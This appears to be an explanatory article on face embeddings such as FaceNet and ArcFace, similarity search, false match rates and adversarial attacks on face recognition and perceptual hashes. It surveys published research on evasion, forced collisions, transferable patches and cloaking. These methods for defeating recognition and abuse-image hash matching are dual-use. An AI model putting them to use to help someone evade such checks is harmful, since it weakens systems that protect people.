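# Learned embeddings such as FaceNet in similarity search, and the adversarial weaknesses they share with neural perceptual hashes

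## Embeddings, similarity search and adversarial examples

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network outputs for an input such as a photograph. Engineers train the network to give similar inputs nearby lists, so the distance between two lists measures how alike the photographs are. FaceNet, a network that Google researchers published in 2015, does this for faces. NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021 as a way to find known images of child sexual abuse, does it for whole pictures and then shortens the result to a string of bits. Because both systems rely on learned embeddings, they share most of their weaknesses. They work well on ordinary inputs but can fail when somebody deliberately alters an image, and occasionally on unaltered images.

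### From a photograph to a distance

*The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes an "embedding contract" between the network and the search software. Training must make the distance between embeddings reflect the kind of similarity the application needs, and the search software then finds the nearest embeddings, whatever they depict. The training task therefore determines what counts as similar. A face network should place two photographs of the same woman close together even if she wears sunglasses in one, while a copy detector should keep those photographs apart and place each near its own cropped and recompressed duplicates.

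*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual steps for comparing faces. Software finds and aligns the face in a picture, a network extracts the embedding, and a comparison step turns two embeddings into a score. If the score clears a threshold, the system reports that the faces belong to the same person. Grother treats "embedding", "feature vector" and "template" as synonyms; "template" is the usual word for an embedding that a system stores when a person enrols.

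Most systems measure how close two embeddings are by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, each a vector of $d$ numbers, the Euclidean distance $\|a-b\|$ is the straight-line distance between them, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pairwise differences. Cosine similarity depends only on the vectors' directions. It is the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\|b\|)$, where $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the pairwise products. It ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction through 0 for perpendicular vectors to −1 for opposite ones.

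Many systems rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. The two measures then carry the same information. Expanding the square gives

$$\|a-b\|^2=\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2-2\,a\cdot b=2-2\cos\theta,$$

because both lengths are 1 and the product $a\cdot b$ is just the cosine. Identical embeddings have squared distance 0, a 60-degree angle gives 1, and perpendicular embeddings give 2. *Hypercube LSH for approximate near neighbors* (2017) uses the same equivalence to move between angles and distances on the sphere. Whichever measure an engineer picks, the nearest face stays the nearest face, and any threshold on one measure converts exactly into a threshold on the other.

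In 128 dimensions, the size FaceNet uses, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Nearly all random pairs are therefore close to perpendicular, and a cosine of 0.5 would be very unusual. Embeddings of real faces are not spread randomly over the sphere, though, which causes much of the trouble with large galleries.

### One comparison or ten million

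Verification compares a query with one stored item, as when a border gate checks a traveller against their passport photograph. Identification searches a gallery of stored items for those close to the query, usually without any claim about who the person is.

The system's owner sets the threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more genuine users but lowers the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as the same person. A raw score means little by itself because every developer uses a different scale. Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gives the pair 6803.72 and another gives 0.4118, but both scores indicate a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. The score from a 2014 algorithm was no evidence of a match, because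 48 per cent of pairs of different people would reach it.

Apple states an FMR of about one in a million for Face ID, the face unlock on its phones. For a phone holding one owner's template, that is strong protection against a random stranger. In a search, however, every item in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. Against $N$ strangers, the expected number of false candidates is $N$ times the FMR. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance of at least one as $1-(1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$. An FMR of one in a million gives the following values.

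| Strangers in the gallery | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A search of 10 million strangers therefore returns about 10 false candidates, whether or not the person sought is in the gallery. To reduce the chance of any false candidate to 1 per cent, the operator would need an FMR of about one in a billion.

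Some pairs of strangers are more likely to match than others, and the arithmetic does not account for this. Grother charts one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal FMR of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, two men born in Poland matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. In a search against 10,000 strangers from his own group, the Polish man would get 0.4 false candidates on average and the Ghanaian man more than 6. The embedding of an individual face can also lie close to unusually many others; researchers call such points hubs. NIST notes that a significant minority of search algorithms adjust their scores so that false positives do not increase with gallery size. For those algorithms, false positives have to be measured in a trial on a real gallery.

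Large searches can still be useful. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people, and current algorithms ranked it first, with a high score, for search photographs that included a shadowed face and a full profile. Under reasonable conditions, a true match scores far above other people's photographs. When there is no true match, the result depends on policy. A system that runs without human review reports only candidates above the threshold. An investigator's system may drop the threshold and return the top eight faces for a person to inspect, even if none is a true match.

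### Finding neighbours without comparing everything

The simplest search measures the distance from the query to every stored vector. According to Douze and colleagues, faster methods become worthwhile at around 10,000 vectors. Beyond that, engineers build an index, a data structure that directs the search to a small part of the gallery, and accept that the search will sometimes miss the true nearest neighbour.

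Random hyperplanes are the easiest example to follow. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, starts by cutting the space in two with a flat boundary through the origin, tilted at random. Every vector on one side gets the bit 1 and every vector on the other side gets 0. The cut separates two vectors only if it happens to pass through the angle between them, so

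$$\Pr[\text{same bit}]=1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

Repeating this with many random cuts gives each vector a string of bits. The number of bits in which two strings differ, called the Hamming distance, can then be used to estimate the angle between the original vectors. Vectors 18 degrees apart differ in about 10 per cent of bits, and perpendicular vectors in about half. This method belongs to a family called locality-sensitive hashing, in which nearby inputs tend to get the same code.

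The index stores each vector in a bucket labelled with the vector's bits, and a search looks only in the query's bucket. If each label uses 16 cuts, two perpendicular vectors share a bucket with probability 1 in 65,536. Vectors 18 degrees apart share one only 19 per cent of the time, so the index keeps 20 separate sets of cuts and the search checks one bucket in each, which raises the chance of finding the near neighbour to 98 per cent. In a gallery of 10 million strangers whose vectors are roughly perpendicular to the query, the search compares the query with about 3,000 of them.

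When the neighbour is farther away, at 45 degrees, the same index finds it only about 18 per cent of the time. The cuts are also made without regard to where the data lie, and Douze and colleagues report that indexes fitted to the data clearly outperform random ones. Meta released their library, FAISS, in 2017, and several commercial vector databases use it or have copied it. It offers two main alternatives to random cuts. One links each vector to a selection of others and follows the links towards the query. The other sorts the gallery into clusters beforehand and opens only those nearest the query. With 10 million vectors in 10,000 equal clusters, opening ten takes 10,000 comparisons to choose the clusters and another 10,000 inside them, or 20,000 instead of 10 million.

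Random cuts are still popular for compressing embeddings. A few hundred bits take up much less space than a few hundred decimal numbers, and a computer can compare them very fast. NeuralHash compresses its embeddings this way as its last step.

### Hashes that tolerate change

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, any change to the file, even to one pixel of an image, produces an unrelated code. Cryptographic hashes are also designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same code. They are therefore useful for checking that a file is intact, but a list of them cannot identify a banned picture that someone has saved again at a different quality.

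Unlike a cryptographic hash, a perceptual hash maps images that look alike to equal or close codes of $k$ bits. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) therefore classes it as a type of locality-sensitive hashing. A perceptual hash also can't be strictly collision-resistant, because it is meant to give many pictures the same code.

The older perceptual hashes are hand-designed. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College, to combat the circulation of child abuse images. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced the release of the code for the company's image hash, PDQ. PDQ uses a discrete cosine transform, which breaks a picture into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and reduces these to 256 bits. Software documentation on pkg.go.dev reproduces the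 recommended rule that two images match if at most 31 of the 256 bits differ. Two hashes made of independent random bits would differ in about 128, but pictures have a lot of structure in common, so this comparison can overstate the margin.

A learned perceptual hash uses a neural network instead of a hand-picked transform. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the output as either a string of bits or an ordinary embedding, and a match as a similarity score at or above a threshold. Face verification uses the same rule to decide whether two photos show the same person. Training can teach the network to ignore edits that its designers didn't think to list. But using a neural network also makes attacks easier, because it is built so that one can calculate how its output responds to a small change in each pixel, a calculation developers rely on to train it.

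### Inputs altered on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives the wrong output. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, date early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters demonstrated in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find such inputs efficiently by treating the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the model's answer. An embedding has no label to change, as a classifier's output does, so the attacker instead tries to move the altered image's distance from another image above or below the match threshold.

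Small changes are enough partly because images contain so many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 of them. If each is shifted by one brightness step, in the direction that moves the output the desired way, the combined effect on the output is large, but no viewer would notice the changes. Another explanation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention, is that networks learn patterns that predict the right answer in training but correspond to nothing a person sees. The two explanations are compatible, but neither has led to a solution, and Vassilev and colleagues still consider designing models that resist such attacks without losing accuracy an open problem.

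The damage an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate the best change directly. Researchers study this mainly as a worst case, though a company that ships its model inside every phone is much closer to it. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters but may be able to submit queries and see the scores or yes-or-no answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against classifiers.

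An attacker without even that can try transfer, which means computing the change on a substitute model and hoping that it works on the real one. It often does to some degree, apparently because models trained for the same task have boundaries in similar places. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less than it seems to, though how much less varies a lot from case to case.

Most real attackers use simpler methods than optimised attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector with 4,600 uncertain cases, 100 of them adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Laboratory success rates are a better measure of what a capable attacker could do than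 of what most attackers will do.

### Four ways to fail

Face recognition and image hashing grew up as separate fields and have separate names for what are largely the same failures.

| Failure | What happens | Name in face recognition | Name in hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An altered input no longer matches its own stored item | Dodging | Hash evasion or hash aversion |
| Forced collision | An altered input matches an unrelated stored item | Impersonation | Adversarial or targeted collision |
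| Natural collision | Two unaltered, visibly different images match | False match | Accidental collision or false positive |
| Inversion | Somebody reconstructs the input, or facts about it, from the stored code | Template inversion | Hash inversion |

The vocabulary is not quite settled. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for any use of an adversarial example to change a model's output, including impersonation. Grother and most writers on hashing use it only for attempts to avoid a match with one's own record. The term "hash aversion" comes from *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025).

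Evasion is generally easier than a forced collision because, as Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020) explain in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, an attacker who only wants to avoid the right answer has many wrong ones to choose from. On the sphere of embeddings, the attacker can evade a match by moving in any direction out of a small region around the stored point, but can force a collision only by moving into one particular small region. The difference in difficulty is smaller when the gallery is large and the attacker is willing to match anyone in it.

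Hashing also has a weakness of its own. *Property-Preserving Hashing* attributes successful evasion to locality-sensitive codes, which are only probably correct. Even when the method works as designed, it gives some pairs of similar images distant codes, and an attacker can search for those pairs.

Collisions can occur without an attacker. Identical twins are the mildest case, since people confuse them too. Grother shows that their scores are well above a threshold set for one false match in 10,000. More strangely, when he gave an algorithm a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels, it returned a high score for a different person, presumably because the network's training data contained nothing like it.

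The threshold links these three failures. Tightening it reduces both kinds of collision but makes evasion easier, and loosening it does the reverse. Changing the threshold does not prevent inversion, because an attacker who has obtained a code does not need to match anything. Operators often store or share codes so that they need not keep the pictures, but this protects privacy only as far as the codes are hard to reverse. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) cites a paper by Hawkes and colleagues on inversion against tools for removing sexual images posted without consent, where the hash stands in for a photograph that the victim wants nobody to see.

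## FaceNet: a network trained to place faces by likeness

Before FaceNet, face embeddings were usually a by-product of networks trained to name the people in their training sets. Engineers removed the layer that did the naming and used the output of an earlier layer, often thousands of numbers per face. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) called this indirect and inefficient, since one could only hope that those numbers would also separate people outside the training set. The three Google researchers instead trained their network directly on the distances between embeddings.

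### From a crop to 128 numbers

The software crops the image tightly around the detected face and resizes the crop to fit the network. FaceNet corrects only the face's position and size, while DeepFace, a rival system from Facebook, also fitted each face to a three-dimensional model. One version of FaceNet, NN3, takes a crop of 160 by 160 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network's input is 76,800 numbers.

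A convolutional network then applies small filters across the whole crop, and each successive layer combines their responses into patterns that cover more of the face. Rectified linear units between the layers leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. These units make the network easier to train but, according to one account, also make it more vulnerable to attack.

The last layer outputs a vector of 128 numbers, one for every 600 input values. The software rescales this vector to length 1, so the squared distance between two vectors ranges from 0 to 4. Schroff and colleagues also tried 64, 256 and 512 numbers and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy.

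### Training on triplets

Training works on three photographs at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ showing the same person, and a negative $n$ showing somebody else. Writing $f$ for the network, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2-\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2+\alpha\bigr).$$

The margin $\alpha$ is 0.2. Suppose the squared distance from the anchor is 0.5 to the same person and 0.6 to the stranger. The same person is closer, but by only 0.1 instead of the required 0.2, so the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. The training program calculates how each weight in the network affects the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Once the squared distances reach, say, 0.45 and 0.67, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

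The triplet loss depends only on the gap between two distances, one to another photograph of the same person and one to a photograph of a stranger. If a woman's photographs lie 0.5 apart and the nearest stranger is at 0.8, every triplet anchored on her photographs has zero loss. A system that accepts any pair closer than 1.24, as FaceNet did in its best-known test, would still match the stranger to her. The threshold is chosen after training, from a separate set of labelled pairs, and is the same for everyone.

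The network learns nothing from most triplets, because it already places a random stranger far away. There are also far too many triplets to use them all, since 200 million photographs, at 25 per person, give roughly a billion billion. Schroff and colleagues therefore picked triplets during training, from batches of about 1,800 faces with around 40 photographs of each chosen person. They used every pair of photographs of the same person in the batch and looked for strangers whom the network placed close to that person.

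Choosing the closest stranger of all as the negative could make the network collapse early in training, giving the same output for every face. This is probably because collapsing can lower the loss. A stranger who is nearer to the anchor than the positive is gives a loss above 0.2, but if the network places all faces at one point, both distances become zero and the loss falls to exactly 0.2. Schroff and colleagues instead used "semi-hard" negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still inside the margin. The stranger at 0.6 is one, since he lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The loss for such a triplet is always below 0.2, so a collapse would raise it.

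### What FaceNet achieved in 2015

The training set contained between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people, and training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors. In a smaller trial, increasing the training set from 2.6 million to 26 million images raised the share of true pairs the network recognised from 76.3 to 85.1 per cent. Another tenfold increase, to 260 million, raised it only to 86.2 per cent.

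FaceNet set a record on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard public test of the time, by judging 99.63 per cent of pairs correctly. With a fixed central crop instead of a face detector, accuracy fell to 98.87 per cent, or three times as many errors. Of the 13 pairs labelled as the same person that FaceNet rejected, five were mislabelled.

The best threshold was 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds of that test. The paper calls it an "L2-distance", which normally means an unsquared distance, but its decision rule uses squared distances, and it plots them from 0 to 4. If the threshold is a squared distance, it corresponds to a cosine of 0.38, or an angle of about 68 degrees. FaceNet could then accept two photographs as the same person even when their embeddings were closer to perpendicular than to identical.

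In a harder test, on a million photographs of people who did not appear in training, the most accurate version still missed 10.6 per cent of true pairs when the threshold was set for one false match in 1,000. Each of the 128 numbers representing a face could be stored in a single byte without loss of accuracy, so a gallery of 10 million faces would fit into 1.28 gigabytes.

### Class centres in place of triplets

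Later systems mostly went back to training a classifier, but changed the training so that it also produced a good embedding. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) abandoned triplets because their number grows very rapidly with the training set and because good semi-hard examples are difficult to find. ArcFace gives each person in the training set a centre, a point on the sphere that training adjusts along with the network's weights. Training compares each photograph with all the centres at once, so there is no need to select negatives.

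For a photograph of person $y$, let $\theta_j$ be the angle between its embedding and the centre of person $j$. The loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}},$$

with $m=0.5$ radians, about 29 degrees, and a scale factor $s=64$. Without $m$ this is the usual loss for a classifier, and it is small whenever the photograph lies clearly nearest to its own centre. Take a photograph 60 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the nearest other. The plain loss is almost zero. With the margin, the 60 degrees count as 89, the other centre appears to be the closer one, and the loss jumps to about 20. Training continues until each face is nearer to its own centre than to any other by a wide angle. The centres then go, and the operator keeps only the network, which in ArcFace outputs 512 numbers.

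Deng and colleagues compared ArcFace with the triplet loss, using the same network and the same half-million training images. ArcFace was slightly more accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild, judging 99.53 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 98.98 per cent for the triplet loss. The gap was wider on pairs of photographs taken years apart, where ArcFace scored 95.15 per cent and the triplet loss 89.98, so ArcFace made about half as many errors. A larger ArcFace model reached 99.83 per cent on Labeled Faces in the Wild with 5.8 million training images, a small fraction of the number used for FaceNet.

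By then the older test could hardly separate good systems. Searching for one person among a million distractors showed a clearer difference, with ArcFace ranking the right face first in 81.0 per cent of searches and FaceNet in 70.5 per cent. Deng and colleagues checked the photographs by hand and found many wrong labels. On the corrected set, ArcFace reached 98.4 per cent.

### Accuracy in 2026

NIST's tests offer the best view of current systems, but they don't show how well any one training method works, because vendors submit finished software. NIST (2020) reported that 2018 search algorithms from at least 30 developers outperformed the best one from late 2013. Neurotechnology, a vendor that takes part in the tests, lists the verification results as of 19 October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. NIST's table covered 451 developers on that date. The last two columns give the share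 of true pairs that an algorithm missed.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best algorithm | Median algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% |
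| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithm misses about one true pair in 700 when it compares visa and border photographs, at a false match rate a thousand times lower than the one at which FaceNet missed one in ten. FaceNet was tested on photographs too different for an exact comparison, but the progress is plainly large. Most of it came before 2023, when the best algorithm already missed only 0.16 per cent of true pairs on the same visa and border test. A bad camera angle now matters more than twelve years of ageing, and the choice of vendor can matter more than either. When both photographs are taken at the border, the median algorithm misses 17 times as many true pairs as the best.

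Search has improved too. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, reports first place in most of NIST's search tests, including one against 12 million people, and over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border searches than its 2025 entry. The gaps between vendors are narrowing, according to *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026). But differences between demographic groups persist in the September results, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

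All these figures describe unaltered photographs, most of them of people who were cooperating with the camera.

### One embedding for several jobs

FaceNet's designers wanted one set of numbers for every task. The distances used for verification and search can also be used to sort a photo collection without any names. The method, agglomerative clustering, starts with each photograph in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. Schroff and colleagues showed one such group from a user's album, which matched photos of the same person despite differences in lighting, pose and even age.

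All of these procedures use only the embedding, not the photograph itself. If a stranger's altered picture has an embedding close to Maria's, a border gate would admit him as Maria, a search for him would return her record, and a photo album would file him under her name. Clustering can spread the error to other pictures. The simplest merging rule joins two groups as soon as any member of one is close enough to any member of the other, so one misplaced picture lying between two people can merge all their photographs. A better index or clustering method cannot fix this because it would use the same 128 numbers. Search depends so closely on the embedding that newcomers to NIST's search test must now meet a minimum standard in verification first, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*.

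Errors can also remain after the network that made them is replaced, because a misplaced stored embedding stays where it is until someone recomputes it. Schroff and colleagues trained an improved network to produce embeddings comparable with the old network's, so that an operator could upgrade without reprocessing every stored photograph. Comparing new embeddings with old ones was more accurate than using the old network alone but less accurate than using the new one throughout. Storing embeddings instead of pictures also carries a privacy risk, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable faces from embeddings.

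### Why small changes can move an embedding

The triplet loss depends only on distances between the embeddings of training photographs. Two networks that give identical embeddings to all 200 million photographs therefore have the same loss, even if adding a faint pattern to a face barely changes its embedding in one network and moves it to the opposite side of the sphere in the other. ArcFace's loss has the same gap, since it depends only on angles between the embeddings of training photographs and class centres. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes the general point that standard training does not require a network to resist adversarial examples.

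Training makes the network resistant to changes that occur in the photographs themselves, such as a different pose or lighting direction. The network also tolerates fairly heavy compression. When Schroff and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality of their test images from 90 to 20, the share of true pairs recognised fell only from 86.5 to 81.4 per cent. But cameras and compression programs don't shift every pixel in whichever direction brings the face closer to one chosen person, so this resistance need not extend to an attack that does.

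A short calculation shows how much such a change can do. Take a stored embedding $b$ and let $s(x)=f(x)\cdot b$ be its cosine with the embedding of an image $x$. The image consists of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for value $i$, meaning the rate at which $s$ changes as that value changes. If $\delta_i$ is the change made to each value, then for small changes

$$s(x+\delta)-s(x)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\delta_i.$$

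Suppose no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. It then equals $\varepsilon n\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average size of the gradients. If the signs of the changes are random, about half the terms are negative and most of the sum cancels, typically leaving about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\bar g$, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

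For NN3's input, $n$ is 76,800. Suppose each value changes by 2/255, which is two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and the average gradient is 0.0005, an illustrative figure not measured from FaceNet. The aligned changes shift the cosine by 76,800 × 0.0005 × 2/255, or about 0.30. Random changes of the same size shift it by about 277 × 0.0005 × 2/255, or 0.001, where 277 is the square root of 76,800.

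Suppose the embeddings of two strangers have a cosine of 0.20, which is a squared distance of 1.6. FaceNet's threshold of 1.24 corresponds to a cosine of 0.38, so the pair needs another 0.18 to pass as one person. The aligned change raises the cosine to 0.50. With the signs reversed and gradients of the same size, a true pair at 0.60 would drop to 0.30 and fail to match. Random noise would need more than 150 times its typical effect to make the strangers match, so a system can look stable in ordinary use.

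This result depends heavily on the illustrative gradient. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats the linear case, where the change needed per input is proportional to the distance from the boundary divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the two strangers, that is 0.18 divided by 38.4, or 1.2 brightness steps. If the average gradient were ten times smaller, the attacker would need 12 steps, and a viewer might well notice a change of that size on smooth skin.

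Research on image classifiers gives reason to expect gradients large enough to matter. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, studied how much a small attack can raise a classifier's loss. For this effect not to grow with the number of pixels, $n$, the average gradient would have to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. With the usual starting weights it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so the effect grows as $\sqrt n$, and doubling an image's width and height doubles it. They proved this for almost all common designs before training and found in experiments that the pattern survives training, although a strong enough penalty on large gradients removes it. They also found that continuing to train past the point of lowest training loss can add a little accuracy while badly damaging robustness. These results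 concern classifiers, not face embeddings, but they are a reason not to treat a low error rate in a NIST table as a sign of resistance to attack.

An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows the difference between the two kinds of robustness. They altered handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, always in the direction that raised the loss, and a network that did well on ordinary digits misread 89.4 per cent of them. A network trained with random noise of the same size still misread 86.2 per cent. Training on adversarial digits reduced this to 17.9 per cent. A network can therefore learn some resistance, but only if its training includes adversarial changes, and neither FaceNet's loss nor ArcFace's includes them.

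### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The calculation assumes that the gradients stay the same as the image changes, which can hold only for small changes. With ten brightness steps instead of two, the formula would raise the cosine between two strangers' faces from 0.20 to 1.7, but a cosine cannot exceed 1. The gradients also vary between photographs and between stored faces, so some pairs will be much harder to push together than the average suggests.

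Researchers disagree about whether real networks are close to linear even over small distances. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, partly because designers favour units that are easy to train, such as FaceNet's. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts this with an older view that adversarial examples occupy rare pockets among the possible inputs. A network of rectified linear units is made up of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the pieces along straight lines from an image. The original and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

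Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that first-order predictions closely matched their measured results. Both findings can be right, because a path can cross many pieces with nearly the same slope, and the total change will then be close to what the first slope predicts even though the function is not strictly linear. Both are also consistent with the weaker claim that large gradients are enough to make a network vulnerable to very small changes. Curvature may increase or reduce this vulnerability, but it is not much of a defence by itself because an attacker can recalculate the gradients as the image changes.

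The calculation also assumes a white-box attacker who controls every pixel that reaches the network. Someone who uploads a file may have that control, but someone standing in front of a camera does not. If they wore or held a printed pattern, the printing, lighting and camera focus would erase changes of two brightness steps before they reached the network. The attacks that researchers have measured on face systems avoid this problem by using larger, visible changes to part of the face, or altered files that never pass through a camera.

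## Altered faces and cloaked photographs

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames whose pattern made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer, even though the frames left most of the face uncovered. Other researchers later used a sticker on a hat to make its wearer harder to recognise. In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) pointed out that such accessories are conspicuous and that their designers needed full access to the model under attack, so an operator could defeat them by updating the model.

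Later attacks need much less access. Researchers have also used the same weakness to help people who do not want to be found, by altering their photographs before a face search engine collects them. This use is harder to sustain than an attack, because the search engine can change after the altered photographs are published.

### A patch that carries over to another network

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, assumed an attacker who does not know a network's design or parameters and can only submit two pictures and read their cosine similarity. They wanted a single grey forehead patch that would let any wearer evade recognition, so it was meant to lower the similarity between the wearer's face and their own reference photograph. They designed the patch using between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, all to an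 ArcFace network, then tested it on a FaceNet network they had not used in the design.

They first pasted the patch digitally onto photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. The table gives the share of true pairs that stopped matching, both for the patch and for two simpler ways of covering the forehead.

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
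| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The computed pattern causes almost the whole effect on ArcFace. On FaceNet, even a patch showing a stranger's forehead prevents two matches in three, and the computed patch adds only 18 percentage points. Much of the apparent transfer to FaceNet therefore comes from its poor tolerance of partly covered faces.

Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, for a minute at a time. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of video frames, depending on the lighting and the gallery, and FaceNet in 92 to 99 per cent. The physical trial did not test a plain patch, so it is hard to say how much the pattern contributed to FaceNet's errors. The frame counts also overstate the attack's success, because ArcFace still recognised the wearer in about a third of frames, and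 a system that follows somebody through a minute of video may need only a few.

A larger trial with face paint shows more clearly how much the choice of network matters. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) painted computed patterns on 20 people, took 1,120 photographs and compared them using ten models. Without paint, the models recognised 99.5 per cent of true pairs on average. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9 per cent and the best computed pattern to 80.2. Individual models varied widely around that average. Two public FaceNet models, whose training sets were far smaller than Google's, fell to 55 and 49 per cent. The largest of the conventional networks stayed at 95 per cent, and three transformers, a newer type of network, stayed between 91 and 94.

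The same pattern had worked much better in simulation, where the ten models recognised only 26 per cent of true pairs in computer-generated pictures of faces wearing it. The simulation still ranked the patterns in the right order, so it is useful for comparing attacks but a poor guide to how well any of them will work on a real face.

### Why separately trained networks fail together

Face networks learn the same task, often from overlapping collections of celebrity photographs, and most use one of a few designs, so they probably rely on some of the same features. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) builds on evidence that good face networks are almost isometries of one another, meaning that the distance between two faces is about the same in each network, even if the individual numbers in the embeddings have nothing in common.

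That concerns ordinary photographs, and an altered one could still behave differently in each network. But an attack can carry over even when the networks agree only slightly. In the worked example for FaceNet, a fully aligned change shifted the cosine by 0.30 and a random one by about 0.001. Suppose the attacker takes the direction of change for each pixel value from a substitute network, and a share $p$ of these directions is also right for the real one. If the right and wrong directions fall on gradients of the same average size, the wrong ones cancel part of the effect, leaving

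$$(2p-1)\,\varepsilon n\bar g.$$

If 60 per cent of the directions are right, the cosine shifts by 0.06, which is a fifth of the full effect but 60 times the shift from random noise. A somewhat larger change to the picture can make up some of the shortfall.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues' *LowKey* (2021) measured transfer between eight face networks, which combined two designs, two depths and two training losses. They altered people's stored photographs and counted how often a search with a fresh photograph still put the right person among the 50 nearest matches. With unaltered photographs, the figure was about 97 per cent for every network. Alterations computed on one 50-layer network cut it to 0.4 per cent on that network, 12 per cent on a 152-layer network of the same design and loss, and between 34 and 53 per cent on the four networks of the other design. This fits Vakhshiteh and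 colleagues' ordering, in which transfer is easiest between networks that share an architecture.

An attacker who doesn't know which network a system uses can compute the alteration on several at once. When Cherepanova and colleagues did this with the four deepest of eight networks, the other four found the right person in only 2 to 4 per cent of searches. An alteration that fools several networks probably exploits something they have in common, which other networks are likely to share. But all eight were trained on the same five million photographs, so such alterations may transfer less well to a company's private model.

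### Cropping, resizing and compression

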